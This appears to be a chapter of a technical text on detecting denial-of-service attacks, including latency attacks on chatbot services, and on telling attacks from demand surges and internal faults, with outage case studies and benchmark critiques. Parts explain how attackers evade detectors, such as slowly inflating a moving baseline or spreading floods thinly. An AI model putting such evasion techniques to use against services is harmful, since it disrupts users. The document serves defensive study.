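The simplest detector raises an alarm when a measurement passes a fixed threshold. If a link normally carries no more than 2 Gbps, an alarm at 5 Gbps will catch any large flood, but legitimate traffic can trigger it too. Xiao and colleagues describe a Tencent address that received sharp spikes in packets at around ten in the morning. A threshold on traffic volume would have marked this as an attack. But the number of source addresses had not jumped, and the sources weren't scattered around the world as a botnet's usually are, so the researchers judged the traffic legitimate.

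An attacker can also stay below a threshold by spreading a flood over many servers in the same network, which is called carpet bombing. *NetRadar* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting such attacks. If 10,000 addresses share a 100 Gbps flood equally, each receives only 10 megabits per second. An alarm set at 100 megabits per second per address won't fire, even though the shared link may be full.

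A moving baseline adjusts the threshold to recent traffic. A common version is

new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × latest measurement,

where α sets how quickly the baseline adapts. The alarm fires when a measurement exceeds the baseline by some margin, such as 50%. This lets the threshold rise during the busy part of the day, but a patient attacker can raise it as well. Suppose α is 0.1, the operator measures traffic once a minute, and an attacker makes the total grow by 3% a minute. The traffic is never more than about 30% above the baseline, so the alarm stays silent while traffic grows tenfold in 78 minutes.

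Comparing traffic with the same hour a week earlier prevents this, but normal traffic varies from week to week. *Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared web traffic on a trans-Pacific link on 1 and 8 January 2024. For pairs of communicating addresses, the number of flows changed by 70% and the number of bytes by 17%. Both days were Mondays, but the first was New Year's Day, so two ordinary weeks would probably differ less.

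### Entropy of source addresses

Entropy measures how evenly requests are spread over their sources. The survey *Modern DDoS Threats and Countermeasures* (2025) lists it among the statistics that detectors use to build a profile of normal traffic. If p_i is the share of requests that come from address i, then

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

If 1,024 addresses normally send equal numbers of requests, the entropy of the source addresses is 10 bits. If one additional machine starts sending as many requests as all the others together, entropy falls to 6 bits. If instead a botnet of 15,360 new addresses joins, each sending as much as a normal user, entropy rises to 14 bits. A detector should therefore raise an alarm when entropy moves far in either direction.

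Entropy can help distinguish a single customer's large download from a botnet's flood of the same volume. However, an attacker can keep the value near 10 bits by combining a few heavy senders with many light ones. A latency attack also hardly changes it, because ten requests a minute are a tiny share of thousands. An operator could instead calculate the entropy of tokens across accounts, which would fall if a few accounts began to receive most of the output.

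### Cumulative sums

A small, lasting rise may never reach a fixed threshold. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become significant:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k).

Here x_t is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Subtracting k tends to pull the sum S_t back to zero when measurements are normal, but the sum keeps growing if they stay high. The alarm fires when S_t exceeds a limit h.

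Suppose a model server's queue normally averages 20 requests, and the operator sets k to 2. An attack begins in minute 7 and adds about six requests to the queue.

| Minute | Requests in queue (x_t) | S_t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 6 |
| 4 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 | 19 | 4 |
| 6 | 17 | 0 |
| 7 (attack begins) | 25 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 11 | 26 | 20 |
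| 12 | 27 | 25 |

With h = 12, the alarm fires in minute 10, the fourth minute of the attack. Lowering h to 4 catches the attack in minute 8 but also causes a false alarm in minute 3. Raising h to 22 delays the alarm until minute 12. No fixed threshold on queue length works on these figures, because the queue is as long in minute 3 as at the worst point of the attack. A threshold of 28 never triggers an alarm, and any lower threshold causes a false alarm in minute 3.

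The detection delay is roughly h divided by the size of the rise minus k. For a rise of 6 and h = 12, this gives 12 / (6 − 2) = 3 minutes. A rise of 3 takes about 12 minutes, and a rise smaller than k might never be detected. Raising h lengthens the delay proportionally but reduces false alarms much faster, at least if the ordinary variation is independent from one minute to the next. Queues tend to stay long once they have grown, so false alarms will be more common in practice than this assumption suggests.

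CUSUM suits latency attacks, which build up over minutes. A simple threshold on frequent measurements is usually better against a flood that peaks in three seconds, and an operator can run both.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

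| | Requests | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 100,000 | 99,000 |
| Legitimate | 999,900,000 | 999,900 |

Only 99,000 of the 1,098,900 alarms are correct, or about 9%, and the detector produces roughly 12 false alarms a second. Even if it caught every hostile request, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%.

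The security researcher Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate problem to intrusion detection. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites his argument that even a 1% false-positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes, enough to make many detectors unusable.

The problem is much smaller during a large flood. If one request in ten is hostile, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. The detector is therefore least reliable against rare requests that take a lot of compute, which flow records also can't reveal. Automatically blocking every flagged request would refuse 0.1% of legitimate requests, enough on its own to use up all the failures allowed under a 99.9% availability guarantee.

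Operators can make alarms more reliable by collecting more evidence before raising one. An account that requests 200 long answers in an hour is much more suspicious than one that requests a single long answer. Collecting more evidence helps only if the detector's errors are fairly independent. A mathematician who triggers the detector with one hard question, for example, will probably keep triggering it with others.

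### Detectors trained on benchmark data

Researchers can train a model on flow records labelled as normal or hostile instead of choosing a threshold by hand. The results on standard datasets are often close to perfect. A common measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected). A standard classifier reaches an F1 score of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of about 2.8 million flows that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated in a test network.

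In 2010 the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson warned against relying on this kind of result. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things it has seen before than at finding new ones, and that real traffic is far more varied than the traffic in a test dataset. Mistakes also take up analysts' time, because someone has to investigate each false alarm.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, later found serious flaws in CIC-IDS2017 and traced many of them to the program that converted packets into flows. Each side of a TCP connection sends a closing packet when it has finished, but the program ended the flow at the first one. The few packets that followed became a separate, meaningless flow with the same label, and these flows made up 25.9% of the dataset.

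The labels were unreliable too. The dataset's creators marked traffic as hostile if it passed between an attacker and a victim during a certain period, whether or not it contained an attack. Of 652 flows labelled as one type of web attack, only 27 remained after Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and removed those in which the attacker sent no data. One denial-of-service tool that was meant to hold connections open instead signalled the server to close them.

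A classifier can score well on such data by learning accidental differences, or shortcuts. In the original dataset, the classifier recognised botnet traffic partly by packets that reset a connection, so it had learned to recognise failed connections. After the corrections, its F1 score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. The average over all traffic was 0.99 before and after, because the common classes dominated it.

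*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* identified further flaws in the labels and the packet capture. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) also examined the dataset's 2018 successor and produced a corrected version of the data.

These weaknesses are common in the field. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten kinds of error and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data at least partly affected 90% of the papers. In 73%, the researchers trained a model with information that would not be available in practice.

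Arp and colleagues also compared Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, with a simple threshold on the number of packets in ten seconds. They used the Kitsune developers' recording of the Mirai botnet spreading through a small network. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of hostile packets and the threshold caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous in the recording that the test couldn't show whether the neural networks were useful, or whether thresholds would also beat them against subtler attacks.

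### Stricter tests

Many researchers split a dataset at random into training and test data. One attack produces thousands of similar flows, so a random split puts near-copies of the training flows into the test data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) kept each attack campaign together and tested the classifier on campaigns that were not in the training data. The table gives the best F1 score for distinguishing attacks from normal traffic.

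| Training and test data | Best F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, unseen campaigns | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, unseen campaigns | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018, unseen campaigns | 0.767 |
| Trained on 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | 0.459 |

The best classifier on unseen campaigns in the original 2017 data missed more than half of the hostile flows. Campos attributes the fall from 0.997 mainly to the random split, but the much better result on the corrected data suggests that bad labels caused much of it. The corrected test was also easier in one respect, because Campos kept only successful attacks.

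Even a score of 0.949 would not be good enough for detecting rare attacks. Precision was 98.9% in that test, but about a quarter of the flows were hostile. The published scores imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3%. If only one flow in 10,000 were hostile, about 3% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

Classifiers designed to identify the type of attack did worse. On the 2018 data, one recognised only 0.2% of DDoS flows. A classifier trained only to find DDoS traffic recognised 68.4%, but about half of its alarms were false.

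### Real traffic

Real networks are harder to study because nobody knows for certain which traffic was hostile. The review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that most public datasets rely on artificial traffic, and that privacy rules prevent recordings of real traffic from being fully labeled.

Schraven and colleagues used real traffic recorded on a link between Japan and the United States in 2011, 2016 and 2021. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had an accuracy of only 83 to 86% on this traffic, compared with 99.9% on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Even the lower figures are less impressive than they look. Judging by the reported scores, 56 to 74% of the real flows were labelled as anomalies, so a detector that flagged every flow would have been right that often.

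The classifier also performed worse on traffic recorded long after its training data. Schraven and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hostile flow above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. On 2021 traffic, a random forest trained on data from the same month scored 0.90, and one trained on data from 2011 scored 0.61. A neural network's score fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79. An operator could retrain far more often than every ten years, but someone would have to label the new data. The labels in this study came from four older detectors, so the scores measure how well the classifiers agreed with those detectors, including their mistakes.

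The Tanchun study focused on floods of web requests. Li and colleagues examined five recordings of real attacks from a large technology vendor's filtering system and found that individual hostile flows looked much like normal ones. Grouping the flows between each pair of addresses made hostile traffic easier to distinguish, because a bot's repeated visits form a pattern that can't be seen in a single visit.

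Their detector, Tanchun, divides each pair's traffic into short periods and rates each period high, medium or low on seven attributes. It uses ratings because a bot's visits may remain frequent and regular even if the attacker changes tools and the exact numbers shift. Tanchun's F1 score averaged 0.988 over public datasets, artificial attacks and simulated changes in traffic. It beat the next-best method by 5.3% when normal traffic changed and by 9.6% when the attacks changed.

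However, the vendor's system had kept no normal traffic, so Li and colleagues compared the real attacks with normal traffic from the trans-Pacific link. Some of the differences they found may therefore be between the two networks rather than between attackers and users.

*NetRadar* combines measurements from the network's entrance and from the servers themselves. This helps against carpet bombing, where the traffic to each server looks harmless. The servers still show signs of strain, and the hostile flows resemble one another. Pan and Zhang reported accuracy above 94% in every scenario, on a mixture of real and simulated data. The system found 85% of the attacked servers even when hostile traffic made up at most a tenth of the total.

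These detectors look for floods and intrusions in network traffic, so their scores don't measure how well they would detect latency attacks on language models. A detector for latency attacks would need token counts, but honest users also produce extreme counts. In the test with olympiad problems described earlier, an alarm at 10,000 tokens would have flagged more than half of the answers. Operators need further evidence, covered in the next section, to tell whether such a load comes from an attack, from customers or from a fault.

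### Encryption, privacy and the load of monitoring

Flow records work on encrypted traffic because they don't include its contents. To inspect the requests, an operator has to decrypt them, which takes processor time and exposes their text in one more place. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 63.65% for the share of application-layer attacks that use encryption, so a filter that skips encrypted requests would miss most application-layer attacks.

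A chatbot's provider has to decrypt prompts for the model to process them. Copying those prompts into logs adds a privacy risk, because more employees can read them there and an intruder can steal them. Most of the detectors described here need only the account, the time and the token counts. These are still personal information, because they reveal when somebody used the service and how much they wrote, but they are much less sensitive than a conversation about an illness.

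Leaving out the text also saves storage. At 500 bytes per request, logging a billion requests a day takes 500 gigabytes daily. Including a 2,000-token prompt in each entry, at about four bytes per token, would add 8 terabytes a day. But without the text, an investigator who finds a suspicious account can't read its prompts. An operator might keep the text for a few days and the counts for longer.

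Monitoring equipment can also fail during the attack it is supposed to detect. Detection systems often send all packets for one destination to the same processor, which makes them easy to count. Xiao and colleagues found that one processor thread was fully loaded at 3 Gbps and lost 20% of the packets at 3.8 Gbps. With the smallest packets, it couldn't keep up with even 1 Gbps. Canopy spreads very large flows over several servers and has the network switch condense packets into short summaries first. This raised the capacity of each server from tens of gigabits to nearly a terabit per second, and Canopy caught spikes that Tencent's overloaded older system had missed.

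### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring program disrupted all of OpenAI's services for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains the outage and states that it involved neither an attack nor a product launch.

OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of computers, managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster had a control plane, which administered the computers, and a data plane, which did the work for users, including running the models. To make its services more reliable, the company's engineers wrote a telemetry service to collect more detailed measurements of the control planes.

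The new service's configuration made every computer in a cluster send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, and the work needed to answer each query grew with the size of the cluster. If that work grew in proportion, the total load grew with the square of the number of computers. A cluster of 5,000 computers would then have 2,500 times the load of a test cluster of 100. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. Its engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

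The data plane could mostly run without the control plane, but programs in the cluster found one another through an internal domain name system that depended on the control plane. Each computer kept copies of recent answers, so programs could still find one another at first. The copies expired over the following 20 minutes. By then the engineers had installed the new service everywhere, and the expired copies caused a surge of new lookups that added to the overload.

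| Pacific time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:51 | Installation on the clusters begins |
| 15:13 | Alarms alert engineers |
| 15:16 | First users are affected; engineers identify the cause |
| 15:20 | Installation finishes on all clusters |
| 15:27 | Engineers begin moving traffic to healthy clusters |
| 15:40 | Disruption reaches its peak |
| 16:36 | First cluster recovers |
| 17:36 | API has largely recovered |
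| 17:45 | ChatGPT has largely recovered |
| 19:01 | ChatGPT and Sora fully recover |
| 19:38 | API and all clusters fully recover |

OpenAI's alarms fired three minutes before users noticed a problem, and engineers knew the cause three minutes after the alarms fired. But the installation continued for seven minutes after the first alarm, and the disruption lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, about six times the monthly downtime allowed at 99.9% availability.

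The engineers spent most of that time trying to regain access to the control planes, which they needed to remove the telemetry service but which were too overloaded to accept their commands. They eventually regained access by simultaneously shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative queries and giving the control planes more computing power. Some clusters then stayed slow because many programs restarted and tried to download what they needed at the same time.

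OpenAI promised to roll out future changes in stages while monitoring both the clusters and the services running on them. It also planned emergency access to the control planes and a way for programs to find one another when a control plane is down.

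## Telling an attack from heavy demand or an internal fault

When a chatbot slows down or returns errors, the cause may be hostile traffic, a legitimate surge or an internal fault. In a legitimate surge, more customers arrive than the servers can handle, for instance after a product launch. An internal fault is a bug, a broken machine or a bad configuration change. It can crash part of a service or make the service overload itself. The monitoring program that disrupted OpenAI in December 2024 caused an overload of this kind.

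Attacks, surges in demand and internal faults need different remedies. Blocking the busiest addresses can stop a flood of attack traffic, but during a surge in demand it turns away paying customers. It also doesn't fix a bad configuration file, which engineers have to replace.

A fault often overloads a system by triggering retries. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 requests a second and can handle 1,200. A bug stops it from answering, and each user's software tries three more times before giving up. The service now receives up to 4,000 requests a second from the same number of users. After engineers fix the bug, the servers can answer at most 30% of these requests, and they may waste time on some whose senders have stopped waiting. The overload can therefore outlast the bug, and a graph of requests per second looks much like one from a flood attack.

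The causes can also occur together. DeepSeek faced both attacks and rapidly growing demand in January 2025. Either can expose a bug that causes no trouble at normal load.

### Does an attack require intent?

Legitimate agents that retry without limit can look like an attack. Suppose 20,000 people use the same company's agent, which repeats a failed request every second until it succeeds. If the model provider has a brief fault, the agents send it 20,000 requests a second from addresses all over the world. The provider's engineers would struggle to tell this from an HTTP flood, and they would have to slow or block the requests in the same way.

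Intent is a useful part of the definition of an attack, even though operators can measure traffic but can't observe motives. Without it, any traffic that denies service to others would count as an attack, including traffic from a company's own customers during a popular product launch. Intent also helps predict what will happen next. An attacker who is blocked by a filter will look for a way around it, while the agents will keep following their program, and their developer will probably correct the program after a phone call.

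A flood of requests can be an attack even if the senders mean no harm, because someone else may have caused it deliberately. In a botnet of home routers, the attacker is the person commanding the botnet, not the routers' owners. Planting false error messages so that honest people's agents keep retrying is also an attack, even though every request comes from an innocent user. A developer who knowingly leaves an agent overloading a service is reckless, which is closer to an attack than an honest mistake is, but the developer still isn't trying to cause an outage.

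It makes sense to include intent in the definition of an attack but leave it out of the emergency procedure, because engineers can limit the agents' requests before they know why so many are arriving.

### Evidence for each cause

| | Hostile traffic | Legitimate surge | Internal fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Many addresses new to the service, or a few accounts with extreme use | Usual customers and new ones, mostly from the usual countries | Usual customers sending more requests each, or the company's own machines |
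| Form of the traffic | Replies to queries nobody sent, unfinished connections, "different" browsers that behave identically | Normal mixture of browsers and apps | Identical requests repeated at regular intervals |
| Timing | Often starts and stops abruptly | Follows a launch, a news story or the daily peak | Often follows a release or configuration change |
| Botnet commands | Researchers may see commands that name the target | None | None |
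| Total demand | Rises | Rises | May stay the same until users start retrying |

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. Attackers can use proxies in the countries where a service has most of its customers. Odd packets are good evidence of reflection, but identical requests may come from a botnet or from thousands of copies of one legitimate program.

A change made shortly before an outage did not necessarily cause it. A company that makes 50 changes a day makes one every 29 minutes on average, so almost any outage will closely follow a change. A recent product launch can also mislead, as it did when OpenAI's chief executive first tried to explain the ChatGPT outages of November 2023. A better test is to undo a suspected change and see whether the service recovers.

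Botnet commands are the most direct evidence of an attack, since they show that somebody ordered one on a specific target. But researchers see these commands only for botnets they already watch, and an attacker who uses rented servers and open proxies may not leave any. The commands also don't prove that the attack caused the outage.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. It affected OpenAI, Anthropic and X, among other companies, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service owned by Cisco. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large DDoS attack, but the company's post-mortem traced the outage to its own bot-detection system (Cloudflare, 2025).

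That system uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. The model relies on a file listing the traits, or "features", that it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new version every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate entries. The software on each machine had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded 200, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, though the number of features would have had to more than triple to pass the limit.)

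Two coincidences made this look like an attack. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again, as it might under repeated waves of traffic. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although another company hosted it and it didn't depend on Cloudflare's network. Some engineers concluded that an attacker might be targeting both, and in the incident chat they worried that the recent attacks by the Aisuru botnet were continuing.

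Other evidence suggested an internal fault. The errors began 15 to 23 minutes after the database change, depending on which of Cloudflare's two start times is right. Visitors also received HTTP 500 errors, which ThousandEyes interpreted as a failure to process requests rather than a problem reaching the servers. A flood that fills a link usually causes timeouts instead. This evidence was not conclusive, because an HTTP flood can also make servers return errors.

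For the first hour and a half, the engineers concentrated on a storage service called Workers KV, whose errors turned out to be a side effect. Redirecting traffic and limiting accounts didn't restore normal service. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file had triggered the outage. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had installed an old one everywhere by 14:30, after which most traffic flowed normally. Cloudflare doesn't specify how long its engineers believed they were under attack, so it isn't clear how much time they lost to the mistake.

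Some customers used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked suspected bots therefore also blocked many real users. After the repair, from 14:40 to 15:30, a backlog of legitimate login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard that customers use to manage their accounts.

### Three chatbots fail on the same morning

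The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to explain because the companies published little about them. The start times below come from *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Start (UTC) | Company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | About 13:23 | An infrastructure issue |
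| Grok | 13:30 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | A routing error that affected some users |

The last failure began 80 minutes after the first. Ticong compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's report that ChatGPT's routing error lasted about 34 minutes. An incident record may stay open while engineers check that a repair has worked, so all three were probably unreachable at once for much less than 93 minutes. Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's status history showed no incident.

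None of the companies blamed an attack or connected its failure to the others. CircleID notes that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Cloudflare's status pages showed no major incident at the time, which makes a shared cloud failure less likely but doesn't rule out a failure at a smaller supplier. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were evidently using the Memphis centre. SpaceXAI didn't name them, and Anthropic didn't identify the infrastructure that had failed. A shared computing centre could explain why Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, but neither company has confirmed this.

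Another possible explanation, that users moved from one service to the next and overloaded it, fits the order of these failures poorly. Suppose ChatGPT has ten times Claude's traffic. If half of Claude's users switched to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's traffic would rise by only 5%. If half of ChatGPT's users switched to Claude, Claude would receive six times its normal traffic, but Claude failed first. The explanation is reasonable in general, since many companies now set up their software to switch to a second provider when the first one fails. But that software would have reached ChatGPT within minutes, not 80 minutes later.

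A small increase can still bring down a system that is close to its limit. OpenAI could check for such an increase by comparing its traffic between 13:30 and 14:43 with that of an ordinary Thursday. It hasn't published those figures, and its description of a routing error doesn't suggest a shortage of capacity.

### The argument that an apparent attack should be presumed real

In November 2026, large outages struck Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and several American banks within five days. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack* (Andriani, 2026), the head of the security company MazeBolt questioned the official explanations. MazeBolt sells DDoS testing, which the article discloses. His argument runs roughly as follows:

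1. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, the FAA's network on 13 November and online banking at several banks on 16 November.
2. The failures looked like denial of service. People couldn't reach the services, systems were saturated and recovery took hours.
3. Three such failures in five days, in unrelated industries, form a pattern that calls for an investigation.
4. The organisations reported "no indication" of an attack, which is weaker than ruling one out after a forensic investigation.
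5. They had a reason to prefer the words "technical issue", because an attack brings questions from regulators, investors and customers.

Andriani doesn't say outright that the outages were attacks, but he compares them to something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck. He implies that an outage with the symptoms of a denial-of-service attack should count as one until somebody shows otherwise.

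The symptoms are weak evidence of an attack because faults produce them too. Suppose one large outage in ten is an attack, and that saturation occurs in 90% of attacks and 60% of other outages. Saturation then raises the probability of an attack only from 10% to about 14%. The FAA's overload came from its own equipment. A newly installed router made about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which is only 200 to 250 a second, yet Andriani describes this as the "textbook definition" of a denial-of-service attack.

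The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite a flaw in the fibre-optic line. This set off a cascade of messages that disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The contractor L3Harris put more of the blame on an incompatibility between two types of router, which a switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse, as Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The two accounts emphasise different causes, but neither involves an attacker.

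Microsoft's outage came from a bug the company had introduced in July while fixing something else, according to the preliminary incident report described in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The bug could make the servers that connect users to their email hang under heavy load, but Microsoft had run its load tests on older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible. On 12 November, nearly 14% of the servers were out of service, traffic from the company's Teams app had moved onto the rest, and American demand was at its daily peak. Some servers hung, so Microsoft's systems sent their users to others, which then hung as well. In under two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. If all the users had kept trying, each working server would have faced more than five times its normal load.

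About three hours after the first major alert, Microsoft's engineers established that total traffic hadn't risen. The load on each working server had grown because so many others were down. This is good evidence against a flood, which adds traffic from outside. A Microsoft executive explained in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) that restarting the servers didn't help at first because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) gives much the same account, but it attributes the unavailable servers to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed them to an unrelated issue.

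Less is known about the banks. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the outage to a release Chase had rolled out earlier that day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*). Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays in transactions involving Chase, so the problems at these banks may have come mostly from the failure at Chase.

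In an article published on 17 November, Andriani wrote that no root cause had been disclosed. But the Microsoft executive had described the July bug the day before, and Lichtenberg had reported Chase's explanation a few hours before the article appeared.

The timing argument depends on how common such outages are. If about 50 outages a year were large enough to make the list, and they happened independently, a given five-day period would include three or more about 3% of the time, or roughly twice a year. With only 12 a year, such a cluster would occur about once in 20 years. Choosing between these figures is hard because people who notice a cluster tend to decide afterwards which outages belong to it.

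A cluster of outages can also have a common cause other than an attack. AI models have been finding software flaws faster than before, and organisations have been rushing to fix them. Raw Story's *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (2026) cites a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the National Security Agency had blamed the outages on such fixes. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive publicly gave a similar explanation. This may well account for some of the banks' problems, but it fits the Microsoft and FAA outages poorly, since Microsoft's bug dated from July and the FAA was installing a router.

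Andriani's distinction between "no indication" and "ruled out" is fair. Microsoft, Chase and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, all said early on that there were no signs of an attack, but they could not have finished investigating by then, which limits how much their denials show. Mullin later put his certainty at 98%. Two days after the FAA's failure, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, thought the router was responsible but remained open to other explanations, and the FBI was helping with the inquiry (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have...*). By December, the FAA and Microsoft had described what failed and why that day, which is much stronger evidence against an attack. Chase has given the least detail, so its case is the least settled.

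The point about incentives is weaker. A company may prefer to call an outage a "technical issue", but calling it an attack lets the company blame somebody else instead of admitting its own fault. Companies that sell DDoS protection also have an incentive to attribute outages to attacks.

Andriani also argues that the cause of an outage matters less than its impact, because an hour offline costs the same either way. That is true for customers and a good reason to test defences in advance, but the engineers on duty need to know the cause, because no traffic filter would have repaired Cloudflare's feature file or Microsoft's servers.

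### How much AI downtime do attacks explain?

Ookla analysed American users' reports on Downdetector, a website for reporting outages, and counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four leading AI services had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

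These figures don't show that AI services became eight and a half times less reliable. Claude received almost no reports in early 2025 and about 3,500 a day in the first quarter of 2026. If Ookla calculated the median over all 471 days it studied, the quiet early months would have lowered Claude's threshold, and growth alone would push more days over it. That would help explain why 43% of the days in one quarter counted as exceptional. ChatGPT had a much higher median, so it needed a much larger failure to qualify. It received roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, the largest one-day total for any of the four services.

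Counts of user reports also include failures that start outside the AI service, which can fail when its cloud provider does. When Amazon's cloud service had a fault in its domain name system in October 2025, users sent more than 315,000 reports.

ICT Business's summary links Claude's bad days to surges in demand, new model releases and instability as use of its coding and office tools grew, and doesn't mention attacks. This suggests that attacks caused at most a small part of the rise. Providers have also publicly blamed attacks for few outages since OpenAI's in 2023 and DeepSeek's in 2025. But Ookla's data can't show what percentage of the rise attacks caused, because Downdetector records that users had trouble, not why. A day with ten minutes of total failure may also count the same as a day with ten hours.

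The share of downtime caused by attacks could also vary a lot from one quarter to the next. The claude.ai website was down for about 14 hours in the 90 days to 26 August 2026, so a single attack that caused two of those hours would have accounted for about a seventh of the total. An operator could calculate the share by recording the cause and duration of every incident, but the result would probably be too low, because the operator would record any unrecognised latency attack as heavy demand.

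## Finding weaknesses before an attacker does

Operators can find and fix many weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. The right fix depends on whether the weakness is a capacity limit or a vulnerability. A capacity limit is the most work a service can do with its current hardware, and an operator can raise it by adding hardware. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a protocol that an attacker can exploit, for example by sending one malformed input that crashes or stalls a server.

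Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second. An attacker has to send more than 100,000 requests a second to overload 100 such servers. But suppose one malformed request crashes a server, which takes a minute to restart. The attacker can then keep all 100 servers down with 100 requests a minute, so adding servers hardly helps. If the load balancer retries failed requests on other servers, a single malformed request may crash several in turn. Google's engineers call such a request a "query of death".

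Some weaknesses involve both limited capacity and default settings. When an attacker fills the KV cache that users share, the delays come mainly from limited capacity, but the default queueing rule makes them worse.

### Scoring a flaw

Most publicly disclosed flaws get an identification number, called a CVE, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, if the harm stays within the flawed component,

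score = exploitability + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. A high loss of availability means that the attacker can stop the component completely, or that a partial loss has serious consequences. Exploitability is highest, at 3.89, when anybody on the internet can easily attack without an account or a user's help.

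| Effect of a flaw that is easy to exploit over the internet | Account needed? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slows the server | No | 5.3 |
| Crashes the server | Yes | 6.5 |
| Crashes the server | No | 7.5 |
| Lets the attacker run any program on the server | No | 9.8 |

Under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw that only stops a service has a base score of at most 7.5 unless it also harms other components. That is too low for a company whose whole business is a chatbot, but the company can mark availability as especially important, which raises its own score for the flaw from 7.5 to 9.3. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, gives the same flaw a base score of 8.7.

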